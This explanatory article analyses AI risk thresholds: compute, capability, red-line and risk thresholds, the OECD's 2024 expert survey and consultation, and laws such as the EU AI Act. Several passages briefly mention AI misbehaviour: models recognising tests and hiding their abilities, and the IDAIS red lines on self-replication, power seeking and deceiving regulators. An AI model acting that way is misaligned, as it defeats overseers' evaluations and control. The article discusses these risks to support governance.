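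This early warning is the main attraction of compute thresholds. A regulator can hear about a model before it exists, and a cloud company can check the developer's figure without seeing the model or its data. The units can be confusing, though. Some documents, including the OECD's consultation page, use "FLOPS", which normally means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip, not the size of a training run.

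A developer that crosses the EU threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10²⁶ and mainly required developers to report to the government.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated because developers keep finding better algorithms. Suppose these improvements halve the compute needed for a given level of capability every year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 5 × 10²⁴ next year and 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years. By then, a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover the original model but miss a new one with the same capabilities.

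The biggest training runs also keep growing, so the same threshold catches more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. A regulator could lower the threshold to catch the efficient newcomers, but would then have more models to check. Raising it would reduce the workload but leave more of the capable models unchecked.

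Developers can also improve a model after the main training run ("pre-training") with little extra training compute. They can let it reason for longer before answering, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on specialised data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. Yet *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) says that improvements made after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵.

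The AI Act's recitals count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data towards a model's total training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%, and that other companies often fine-tune the same model repeatedly. This argument is weaker now, because developers use far more compute on reinforcement learning after pre-training than they did in 2024.

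### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is closer to what people worry about. The developer describes a dangerous ability in advance, tests for it, and adds safeguards if the model has it. For example, a developer might decide that only vetted security firms may use a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help.

Evaluations usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomy. Testers also need to look for abilities that do not show up in ordinary use, so a serious evaluation includes fine-tuning the model and giving it tools.

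The developer usually does the testing, because outsiders need its permission to test a model before release. It also has to train at least part of the model before testing it, so thieves could steal a dangerous model before anyone knows it is dangerous. A compute threshold can help because a company that expects a very large training run can improve its security before the run starts.

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. The model could also recognise the test and hide what it can do. The people who run the tests often work for a company that would lose money if the model crossed the threshold.

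Even a perfect capability test would not measure risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies setting capability thresholds have mostly considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it is to do so. A model that can explain how to attack a power grid is less dangerous if few people want to attack one and the grid is well defended.

The term "capability threshold" is ambiguous. The OECD's definition covers both a model's capabilities and whether its mitigations are adequate, but Schuett and colleagues note that others use the term for capabilities alone. So "this model has crossed a capability threshold" might mean that the model can do something dangerous, or that it can do so and lacks adequate safeguards.

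### Red lines

In the threshold survey, a red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the mitigations. If the company in the example above treated breaking into networks as a red line, it would have to stop even if it vetted its customers.

The best-known list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, counted 24 signatories at the meeting in Beijing in March 2024. They included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*, Stuart Russell, who co-chairs the OECD's Expert Group. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five lines:

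1. **Autonomous replication or improvement:** no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
2. **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
3. **Weapons:** no system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
4. **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
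5. **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The other four lines depend on the line on deception, because nobody could trust a test for them if a system could reliably fool the testers. The line on power seeking is about what a system does, so it does not quite fit the OECD's definition, which covers only what a system can do. Several lines also use words such as "unduly" and "substantially", which a regulator would have to define before a company could know whether it had crossed a line. The line on self-improvement would still let a company use AI to build better AI if people approved and helped, but the statement does not specify how much help is required.

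IDAIS wants governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. It also wants developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines, which they could do with thorough tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

If a system behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, we can say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 uses. That still allows up to 1,000 failures a day if people use the system a million times a day. The estimate also assumes that real use resembles the tests, which is least likely when someone is trying to misuse the system. A proof of good behaviour would be much stronger, but nobody knows how to write one for a large AI model in the real world.

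An absolute ban, or red line, also gives a company a strong reason not to look for dangerous abilities in its model. Under a capability threshold, a company that finds one can add safeguards and carry on, while under a red line it may lose the whole model. This is a good reason for outside testing. Campaigners have nevertheless kept pressing for bans, and in September 2025 The Future Society helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on enforceable limits.

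### Risk thresholds

Other dangerous industries often have limits on risk itself. US nuclear operators, for example, must show that the chance of serious damage to a reactor core is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, according to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. In the four industries they studied, governments generally decide how much risk is acceptable and companies have to prove that they stay within it, whereas AI companies mostly do both.

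Risk is probability times severity. In this invented example, a company wants to release a model that is very good with industrial control systems. Analysts put the chance of an attack on a water supply that kills 1,000 people at 1 in 100,000 a year without the model and 3 in 100,000 with it:

Added risk = 2/100,000 × 1,000 deaths = 0.02 expected deaths a year

When a danger already exists, Koessler and colleagues recommend counting only the risk that AI adds, in absolute terms. Saying that a model triples the risk doesn't show how much risk it adds, since even a rise from 1 in a billion to 3 in a billion triples it.

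The company then needs limits. Koessler and colleagues cite UK limits for transporting dangerous substances, under which an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable at an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 and acceptable at 1 in a million. If a regulator applied the same limits to the risk the model adds, that risk would fall between them.

In this middle zone, the company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle that comes from a British law of 1974. It must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Here is how that might work if the regulator values preventing a death at $10 million:

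| Safeguard | Expected deaths avoided per year | Value | Annual cost | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check customers' identities | 0.01 | $100,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Review suspicious use | 0.005 | $50,000 | $100,000 | Probably |
| Cancel the release | 0.005 | $50,000 | $50 million | No |

The review of suspicious use would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test because it costs twice what it is worth. ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) probably still requires it, because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The principle sets no fixed ratio at which the duty ends, which is one reason critics call it vague.

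The example also shows that this calculation may require little spending to prevent an unlikely disaster. Removing the entire added risk would be worth only $200,000 a year. A 2-in-a-billion chance of killing 10 million people also comes to 0.02 expected deaths. Many regulators distinguish between such cases by setting separate limits for different numbers of deaths, but these limits vary widely. Among the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

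Companies can also make a limit easier to meet by dividing up the risk. If a regulator allows the same probability for each type of attack, ten types could together add ten times as much risk as one. US rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

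The biggest problem is that the estimate could be badly wrong. If the analysts' figure of 2 in 100,000 is ten times too low, the release is unacceptable. If it is thirty times too high, the company doesn't need to do anything more. An error of either size is quite possible for an attack that has never happened. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might attack, so neither has all the information needed for the estimate. A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to prefer a lower figure.

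Koessler and colleagues distinguish two ways to use a risk threshold. In direct use, the company compares the estimated risk with the limit before it decides whether to release the model, as in the example above. In indirect use, the company uses the risk threshold to help set a capability threshold, then tests the model for that capability.

Indirect use requires a risk model, which sets out the steps from a capability to the harm. Suppose the limit on added probability is 1 in 100,000 a year, and ten groups a year would use the AI model to attempt an attack. The AI model can then raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in a million. If safeguards keep nine of the ten groups out, the limit for the remaining group is 1 in 100,000, so the company could safely offer a more capable model. The capability threshold is the point at which tests suggest that the AI model gives attackers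 more help than this.

Indirect use still depends on the same shaky guesses, but experts can debate them once, in public, instead of before every release. Koessler and colleagues recommend mainly indirect use for now, with decisions based mostly on capability thresholds. They would let risk estimates inform decisions, but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable.

### The argument over compute

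The experts in the OECD's survey disagreed about compute thresholds, and two papers from 2024 set out the main positions. Hooker (2024), *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, she headed the research lab at Cohere, an AI developer. Cohere also published a policy primer based on her essay. The company had a commercial interest in the rules, but her arguments do not depend on that interest.

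Her main evidence is that small models have been overtaking large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the average daily best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

However, compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. By the rule of thumb above, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about 7 × 10²³ operations, while one with 176 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens uses about 4 × 10²³. So a small model that beats a large one has not necessarily used less compute. The leaderboard scores have the same weakness, though better data and training methods surely explain part of the rise.

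Hooker's stronger argument is that researchers can predict fairly well how more compute improves a model's ability to guess the next word, but are much worse at predicting which new abilities will appear. A government that picks 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ therefore cannot show that danger begins there, and she found that none had tried to justify its number. The US executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. One model soon exceeded it by a factor of six but did not appear notably more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

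Heim and Koessler accept much of this. Compute predicts a model's error rate, which predicts its abilities, which predict its risk, and each link is imperfect. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but argue that it is good enough for a first filter to select models for closer examination. Capability tests should then be used to determine which safeguards are necessary, in their view. The EU already does something similar with online platforms, which face extra duties once they have 45 million monthly users, although a large platform is not necessarily harmful.

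They also argue that the alternatives are worse for this purpose. Nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, and a developer could deliberately make its model score badly on a benchmark without weakening it much. But a developer that cuts training compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model.

Hooker proposes a moving threshold. Regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked on an index that combines compute with other measures, such as tests for biological risk. This would keep the workload predictable. If companies released 200 models in a year, regulators would check 10 to 20. But the ranking would measure only relative risk. If 50 of the 200 were dangerous, at least 30 would go unchecked, and if none were, regulators would still check at least 10. Regulators would also need data on all 200 models, so most developers would have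 to report something anyway.

The right kind of threshold depends on what happens when a model crosses it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if developers only have to register a model, wrongly including one does almost no harm. It adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate AI systems well. Hooker's objections matter much more if a government uses compute to decide which models to ban, a use that Heim and Koessler also oppose.

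The case for a filter is weaker for dangerous models that use little compute. Capability tests can clear a harmless model that the filter flagged by mistake, but a dangerous model that the filter missed would not be tested. A company could train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, a technique called distillation, and stay far below 10²⁵ operations. Heim and Koessler say that other laws partly cover low-compute models. A lower threshold would cover more of these models but require many more registrations.

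## What the 2024 survey and public consultation on thresholds found

According to the OECD summary of the Expert Group's meeting on 25 June 2024, some members wanted to work on thresholds, and one suggested surveying experts outside the group, especially in academia and civil society, since companies already give advice regularly. The OECD opened a public consultation on thresholds a month later. Hooker and Heim, who disagree about compute thresholds, both took part. An expert survey followed in September.

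Schuett and colleagues published the results of the survey and the consultation in August 2025. They work for the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. Their research paper does not bind any government.

### How the organisers collected the answers

The consultation ran from 26 July to 1 October 2024, three weeks longer than the OECD had first announced. Anyone with a Google, Microsoft, Apple or Disqus account could answer six open questions:

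1. Which publications on AI thresholds are useful?
2. How appropriate are thresholds based on compute?
3. How valuable are other types, and what are they?
4. How can governments or companies set thresholds and measure systems against them?
5. What requirements should apply to systems that exceed a threshold?
6. What else should the OECD keep in mind?

Forty-five people took part. Two policy analysts labelled the comments separately, then compared their labels and settled the differences. Schuett and colleagues do not report how often the two agreed at the start, which would have shown how much the counts depend on judgement. On the consultation's web page, *Public consultation on AI risk thresholds*, the OECD encouraged participants to discuss each other's comments. People who can read earlier answers may repeat them, so 25 mentions of a point are not quite 25 independent opinions.

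The survey's organisers invited 379 experts, 268 from the OECD's network and 111 AI researchers from outside it. The outside researchers had a median of 2,250 citations. The organisers extended the deadline three times, and 166 people (43.8%) took part. They answered between mid-September and mid-October, while the US executive order and its compute threshold were still in force.

The survey had 98 statements grouped under 13 questions. Respondents rated each statement from "strongly disagree" (-2) to "strongly agree" (+2) or answered "I don't know". Mean agreement (M) is the average of these ratings.

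Schuett and colleagues report mean scores for 90 of the 98 statements, and 82 of those means are above zero. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, and many of these described measures that sound sensible. A mean of 0.3 is therefore a poor result here, even though it technically indicates agreement.

### Outside checks and who should set thresholds

Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has exceeded a threshold (a score of 1.56). They also agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54), that thresholds need regular updates (1.47), and that governments should be able to enforce them (1.46).

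The agreement on verification is less significant than it looks, because probably nobody would argue for a threshold that can't be checked. Verification becomes controversial when it requires trade-offs. An auditor can estimate training compute without seeing the model, but needs access to the model, the developer's test results and details of the safeguards to judge whether the model gives real help to someone building a weapon. Respondents preferred capability thresholds to compute thresholds by a wide margin, although capability thresholds are harder to verify. They scored each statement separately, so they never had to choose between a measure that outsiders can check easily and one that is more closely tied to the danger.

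Their demand is still largely unmet. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies' published capability thresholds differ so much that third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one.

Respondents preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to do the checking over state bodies (0.89) and the companies themselves (0.79). Support fell to 0.46 for "unaccredited or accredited" auditors, so respondents cared specifically about accreditation. An accreditation scheme can't work until someone decides what an auditor of advanced AI needs to know.

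The clearest rejections came on the question of who should set thresholds:

| Who should set thresholds | M |
|---|---|
| A panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | -0.03 |
| Governments alone | -0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | -1.03 |
| AI companies alone | -1.43 |

The two lowest-rated options are close to the arrangement under the Seoul commitments. Respondents had reason to distrust it, because they also agreed that companies may play down risks, on purpose or not, to stay below a threshold (1.44).

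A panel is easy to support because it excludes nobody, but the statement did not specify what happens when its members disagree or whether a government could overrule them. Some respondents would also gain a place on the panel, since nearly half worked in academia or civil society. When the organisers asked whose input thresholds need, academic institutions (1.43) and civil society (1.28) ranked highest, ahead of intergovernmental organisations (1.19), companies (1.12), the people most affected (1.04) and the general public (0.66). Some respondents warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute, which is a fair point about model testing but a weaker one about how much risk people should have to accept.

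### What should happen when a model crosses a threshold

Respondents wanted stronger responses to red lines than to capability thresholds, and the weakest responses to compute thresholds:

| Response | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the company's board | Not asked | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| Tell an independent public body | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Tell the government | 0.65 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
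| Pause development and deployment | Not asked | 0.83, if the company cannot add adequate mitigations | 1.27 |

The order fits the purpose of each type. In every column, an independent body scored slightly higher than the government. The questionnaire gave the EU's AI Office and the US Federal Trade Commission as examples of independent bodies, but the AI Office is part of the European Commission, so some respondents may not have seen much difference between the two options.

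The scores for pausing depend on the wording. In an earlier question, respondents gave 0.93 to using red lines to decide whether to pause development. A red line by definition applies regardless of mitigations, so that statement means nearly the same as the one that scored 1.27. The difference of about 0.3 came from the change of wording, and perhaps from the loss of some respondents between the two questions. Gaps of that size between statements are therefore weak evidence that experts prefer one policy to another.

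The questions about the number of risk thresholds show the same problem. Respondents supported one threshold above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91). These make two tiers, but the statement that there should be two such tiers scored only 0.02. Many respondents probably read it as "exactly two", since the idea of having more than two scored 0.50. An official who quoted only the 0.02 would conclude that experts doubt the two-tier scheme, even though they support both parts of it.

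Respondents also tended to agree with ideas that are in tension with each other. They agreed that risk thresholds should be based on those in other industries (0.61), but agreed more strongly that those thresholds might not apply to AI (0.82). These views are compatible if the nuclear limits are adapted rather than copied, but the scores don't show what respondents would adapt. Respondents agreed about as mildly with basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63) or cost-benefit analysis (0.59), and were neutral about inferring acceptable risk from activities such as driving (-0.02). The survey therefore gives governments little help in choosing a numerical threshold.

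Respondents most wanted companies to check models before deployment (1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and whenever they release a new version (1.30). They showed less support for checks during training (0.83) or before it (0.46). Little except compute can be measured before training, so doubts about compute may explain the lowest score. Checks before deployment scored highest, but they do not cover theft or internal use before release.

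### Compute thresholds and the private sector

The statement that some thresholds should be defined by training compute scored 0.28, compared with 1.13 for capability thresholds, 1.07 for risk thresholds and 1.01 for red lines. Respondents also differed most on this statement. They more strongly supported using compute to select systems for further scrutiny (0.68), as Heim and Koessler recommend.

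Respondents agreed much more strongly that compute should not be used alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risks (1.20). This does little to settle the argument, because Hooker and Heim could both agree with the statement. The wording probably also raised agreement, because it opened with a reason for the conclusion: "Since training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk".

Private-sector respondents were more sceptical than the others. On using compute to identify systems for scrutiny, they averaged -0.167, compared with 0.788 for everyone else. Schuett and colleagues describe the private sector as tending to disagree, but -0.167 is close to neutral, and the gap between the two groups matters more.

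The paper gives no group sizes for this comparison, but they can be estimated from the averages. For the five statements it reports as having large gaps between the sectors, every private-sector average is a whole number of twelfths (-0.167 is -2/12), and every average for the other group is a whole number of thirty-thirds (0.788 is 26/33). The groups were therefore probably 12 people from companies and 33 from elsewhere. Groups of 24 and 66 could produce the same averages, but only if all ten totals happened to be even. In a group of 12, one person switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would raise an average of -0.167 to 0.167.

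The gap is still unlikely to be due to chance alone, because it is about three and a half times its standard error, a measure of how much a difference between two samples would vary by chance. Its size is much less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.5 points.

The other four gaps help explain it. Company respondents were less worried about the limits of existing model evaluations (0.667 against 1.455), and someone who trusts evaluations has less need for a crude filter such as compute. They were also less willing to make companies notify an independent public body about capability thresholds (0.5 against 1.333) and less supportive of basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (-0.083 against 0.697). They leaned against separate thresholds for models that anyone can download (-0.417 against 0.515). Self-interest could explain much of this, since companies would have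 to do the notifying. Experience could too, since company staff run most of the evaluations and may know better than outsiders what those evaluations can detect.

### What an average of zero can hide

Respondents rated the statement that exceeding a risk threshold should not be part of a strict decision rule, such as a ban on deploying the system, because current methods of estimating risk are unreliable. The mean response was exactly 0.00, one of the most important results for governments. The wording is awkward because respondents who wanted the ban had to disagree with the statement.

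An average of zero can come from very different groups. Here are three invented ones of 100 people each:

| Answer | Indifferent | Mildly split | Polarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree (+2) | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Somewhat agree (+1) | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Neither (0) | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Somewhat disagree (-1) | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Strongly disagree (-2) | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.89 | 2 |

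A government could adopt a strict rule without much resistance if experts were indifferent to it. If experts were polarised, half would strongly oppose the rule and half would strongly support it.

Schuett and colleagues do not report the standard deviation for the strict-rule statement, but two of their lists narrow down how people answered. One gives the five statements with the most "neither" answers, the lowest at 21.7%. The other gives the five with the largest standard deviations, the lowest at 0.903. The strict-rule statement is not on either list, so fewer than about 22% of respondents were neutral, which rules out the indifferent group, and the standard deviation was below 0.903, which rules out the polarised one. If both lists are right and cover the same respondents, the real answers must have looked much like the middle column, with about two in five leaning each way and very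 few people holding a strong view.

The same reasoning applies to the -0.03 result for letting governments and companies set thresholds together. Weak opinions can change with better evidence, so both results give some reason to think that better risk estimates would change people's views. Neither result shows that experts support or oppose a ban.

The statement combined a policy with a reason for it, so even a respondent's agreement or disagreement is ambiguous. For example, an expert might oppose strict rules because a risky medical system could save more lives than it takes. She would agree with the policy but not with the reason, and could reasonably have answered either way.

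### What the consultation added

On compute, the consultation largely matched the survey. Of the 45 participants, 25 called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and 14 said a fixed number soon becomes outdated. But 19 thought compute is useful because it indicates a model's capabilities before anyone builds or releases it, and 12 liked that it is quantifiable. Twenty-six wanted compute thresholds to complement other types of threshold, three thought they were enough by themselves, and four strongly opposed them. If those three groups don't overlap, about four in five of the people who took a clear position wanted a combination.

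The consultation's main contribution was to raise ideas that the survey did not cover. Eleven participants proposed autonomy as a criterion, meaning that a threshold would depend on whether a system can do dangerous things by itself, such as copying itself or manipulating people as well as an expert could. The survey had no statement about autonomy. The closest was a statement in its last question, which proposed that capability thresholds should depend more on what a system is inclined to do and not only on what it can do. Schuett and colleagues chart the answers to that question but do not discuss them.

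Eleven of the 45 participants mentioned autonomy without being asked about it, whereas compute had its own question. Eleven is therefore a minimum, since the other 34 did not necessarily disagree.

Fourteen participants suggested thresholds based on where a system is used and how many people it reaches, which would cover modest models with very large audiences. Five suggested economic impact, such as the value AI adds by automating research and development. The survey had started before the consultation closed, so the organisers could not turn the public's suggestions into statements for the experts to score. Running the consultation first would have fixed this but taken a few more weeks.

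The question format made a large difference to the results on pausing. Experts strongly supported pausing for red lines when the survey offered it as an option. In the consultation, where people had to propose their own requirements, 15 suggested continuous monitoring and testing, 13 accountability and liability, 10 detailed mitigation measures, and 5 outside evaluation through licences or certificates. Schuett and colleagues report no count for pausing.

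### Submissions that disagreed

Schuett and colleagues quote from submissions without naming the participants. One defended compute as "a single, clear, and objective metric" and a good first line of defence against rapid change. Another argued that because training compute is expensive, a compute threshold targets rich companies and spares small ones.

A critic replied, in effect, that thresholds only seem objective because companies can game the number. Another warned that a threshold set too high would be "a decorative measure" that misses models already causing harm. That warning can be right even if thresholds are objective, because an objective number can still be set at the wrong level.

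Thirteen participants suggested risk thresholds, but one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Two organisations with people in the consultation have responded to this kind of uncertainty in opposite ways. The International Center for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* argues that reasonable but imperfect interim thresholds, with a commitment to update them, would protect the public better than waiting. Eva Behrens, who took part in the consultation, co-wrote the institute's earlier study of other industries. Cohere, where Hooker worked, cites a similar lack of evidence in arguing for caution about static thresholds and for clearer methods of counting FLOP.

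They disagree partly about the consequences of an early mistake, which depend on whether crossing the threshold triggers a test or blocks a release. A government that has defended a number in public may also find that number hard to change. An institute that fears catastrophe and a company that sells models will weigh these consequences differently.

In its letter *Comments of ACT*, ACT | The App Association, a trade association of small technology companies, supports "responsible and pro-innovation governance" and asks the OECD to align with the association's AI principles and healthcare framework. The association takes no position on compute or any other type of threshold. This is a little surprising, because the argument that compute thresholds spare small developers applies to companies like its members.

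Schuett and colleagues count 45 participants but list 47 names, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and someone identified as Herp Derpingson. Two of the names belong to the people who signed the App Association's letter, so the list may include more than one name for some joint submissions, which could explain the difference.

### How far to trust the numbers

Around 160 people answered the early questions, but only about 112 to 114 answered the last ones. The questions about what to do when a model crosses a threshold came near the end. If people who dislike thresholds gave up sooner, the later scores are too high.

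A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. About 115 people gave an average of 1.27 for pausing when a red line is crossed. Suppose that the 45 who had left by then would have averaged -1:

(115 × 1.27 - 45) / 160 ≈ 0.63

Under this assumption, the score for pausing over red lines halves but stays positive, while the score for pausing over capability thresholds falls from 0.83 to about 0.33. Support for pausing over red lines is therefore fairly robust, but support for pausing over capability thresholds could be much weaker than it looks.

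Of the respondents who gave a location, 31% lived in the United States, and two-thirds in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Canada. These percentages fit the 116 people who finished the survey (36 out of 116 is 31%), so they probably exclude those who dropped out. The organisers invited researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but the published figures don't show whether any replied, or how many of the 111 outsiders took part. An OECD summary from November 2024 attributes all 166 responses to the OECD's own network, which conflicts with the account by Schuett and colleagues.

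The survey also drew on a small circle of specialists. Researchers who had written policy papers on compute and risk thresholds helped improve its statements. The respondents who agreed to be named include Heim, two people from GovAI (one of whom co-wrote the paper on risk thresholds with the survey's lead author) and at least two OECD employees. In the consultation, participants most often recommended the papers by Koessler and colleagues (11 times), Heim and Koessler (eight) and Hooker (seven). One submission proposed, in nearly the same words as the survey, that developers notify their board, the government and an independent body "such as the EU AI Office or the FTC".

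When Schuett and colleagues observe that a result is consistent with the literature, they are partly comparing the respondents' answers with their own writing. This does not make the respondents wrong. There were few specialists on AI thresholds in 2024, and leaving out the people who had written about them would have been odd.

There are several slips in the paper:

- 116 people finished the survey and 55 did not, which adds up to 171, not 166.
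- The gap between sectors on compute is -0.955, but the confidence interval printed beside it runs from -0.148 to -0.43 and so excludes it. The first figure was almost certainly meant to be -1.48, since the midpoint of -1.48 and -0.43 is -0.955.
- Participants recommended 79 publications and other resources, but the categories add up to 78.
- The charts for questions 10, 11 and 12 seem to have each other's titles.

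These minor errors don't change any conclusion, but a reader relying on the charts could mistake views on notifying governments for views on who should verify thresholds. The errors matter more because outsiders cannot easily check the other results. To protect respondents' anonymity, the organisers did not publish demographic data or written answers, so nobody else can recalculate the gaps between sectors.

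The survey's most serious gap is that none of its 98 statements was about whether thresholds are a good way to govern advanced AI. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have implied that thresholds are desirable, and that some participants questioned the whole approach. Four participants thought the fixed answers were unsuitable for people who rejected the survey's assumptions. Someone who considers thresholds useless can still agree that any threshold should be verifiable, so the 1.56 score includes an unknown number of people who oppose thresholds.

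Members of the Expert Group raised the same issue when they heard the preliminary results on 14 November 2024. According to the OECD summary, they suggested that a threshold suits cases where risk rises substantially above a certain value, and gave speed limits as an example. Yet the risk of driving rises smoothly with speed, and a car at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 49. The limit is useful because drivers can see their speed, the police can measure it, and everyone knows the number in advance. By that standard, a threshold for AI needs a reliable way to measure what it limits, but it does not need to mark the exact point where danger begins.

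Some members said that such an instrument was missing, because people can measure much less about AI than they would like to. Others separated the level of risk, which researchers can investigate, from the amount of risk a society should tolerate, which is a matter of values. Better tests would help establish the level of risk, but how much to tolerate would remain an open question even if all 166 respondents agreed on how dangerous a model was.

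## What happened to thresholds after the consultation

On 7 February 2025, three months after the Expert Group heard the preliminary results, the OECD brought them to a two-hour session on thresholds in Paris. It held the session with the UK's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute a week later) as part of a scientific conference that ran alongside the AI Action Summit.

According to the OECD's event page, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Perset presented the survey, and Robert Trager of Oxford, who co-wrote the survey, moderated both panels. The speakers included staff from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. OpenAI and Anthropic already had thresholds, but neither had a speaker.

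### The Paris session

Participants disagreed about how far risk thresholds in aviation and nuclear power could serve as a model for AI. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The OECD's blog post on the session takes this figure from Koessler and colleagues. Some participants thought a similar limit would be hard to set for AI, because the systems keep changing, have many uses and have caused few recorded incidents. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

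That reply is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't solve the estimation problem. Engineers calculate tiny probabilities by dividing a machine into parts. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems and each fails once in 1,000 flight-hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Nobody can yet divide a language model into parts that fail independently, so a developer would need billions of hours of use to observe a failure that rare.

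The post describes an "emerging consensus" on which dangers matter, because developers' frameworks mostly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. Participants warned against groupthink, a reasonable concern given that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. They also warned against applying one standard to every danger, because cybercrime is well documented and autonomous AI is not.

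As next steps, the organisers published a list of open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, and an email address for researchers working on them. The Centre for Future Generations had hoped for much more. Its paper *AI risk thresholds*, written before the summit, urged countries to agree on interim thresholds and commit to setting up national AI regulators by the end of 2025. The political mood was against such commitments. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a summit that "pivoted to boosterism" and exposed deep divisions between governments.

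### What the OECD has issued since

The OECD does not appear to have issued a threshold for advanced AI, or guidance on setting one, since the consultation. The August 2025 survey paper reports opinions. Eunseo Choi, one of its authors, lists the consultation and the Paris panel among her OECD work, but no later project on thresholds (Choi, *Projects*).

The closest thing to thresholds since the consultation is the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary questionnaire for AI developers. Its questions, based on a G7 code of conduct, cover how companies assess risks, handle incidents and share information. The first round, in 2025, produced 25 reports. A company can describe its own thresholds in its report, but it doesn't have to meet anyone else's. In May 2026, the OECD launched a second version, designed mainly to attract small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). That will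 broaden participation, but few of those firms are likely to build models near a dangerous threshold.

### Thresholds in law

Four sets of rules use, or have used, training compute to decide which developers have extra duties:

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks | Duties apply since August 2025 |
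| US executive order | 10²⁶ | Report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's frontier AI law | 10²⁶ | Report on new models and serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore has extra duties in the EU but not in California. Under the EU rules, a developer can try to show that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the compute used, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk or change the threshold.

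Compute only determines whether the law covers a developer. In California, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers choose their own thresholds, but the state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its published framework.

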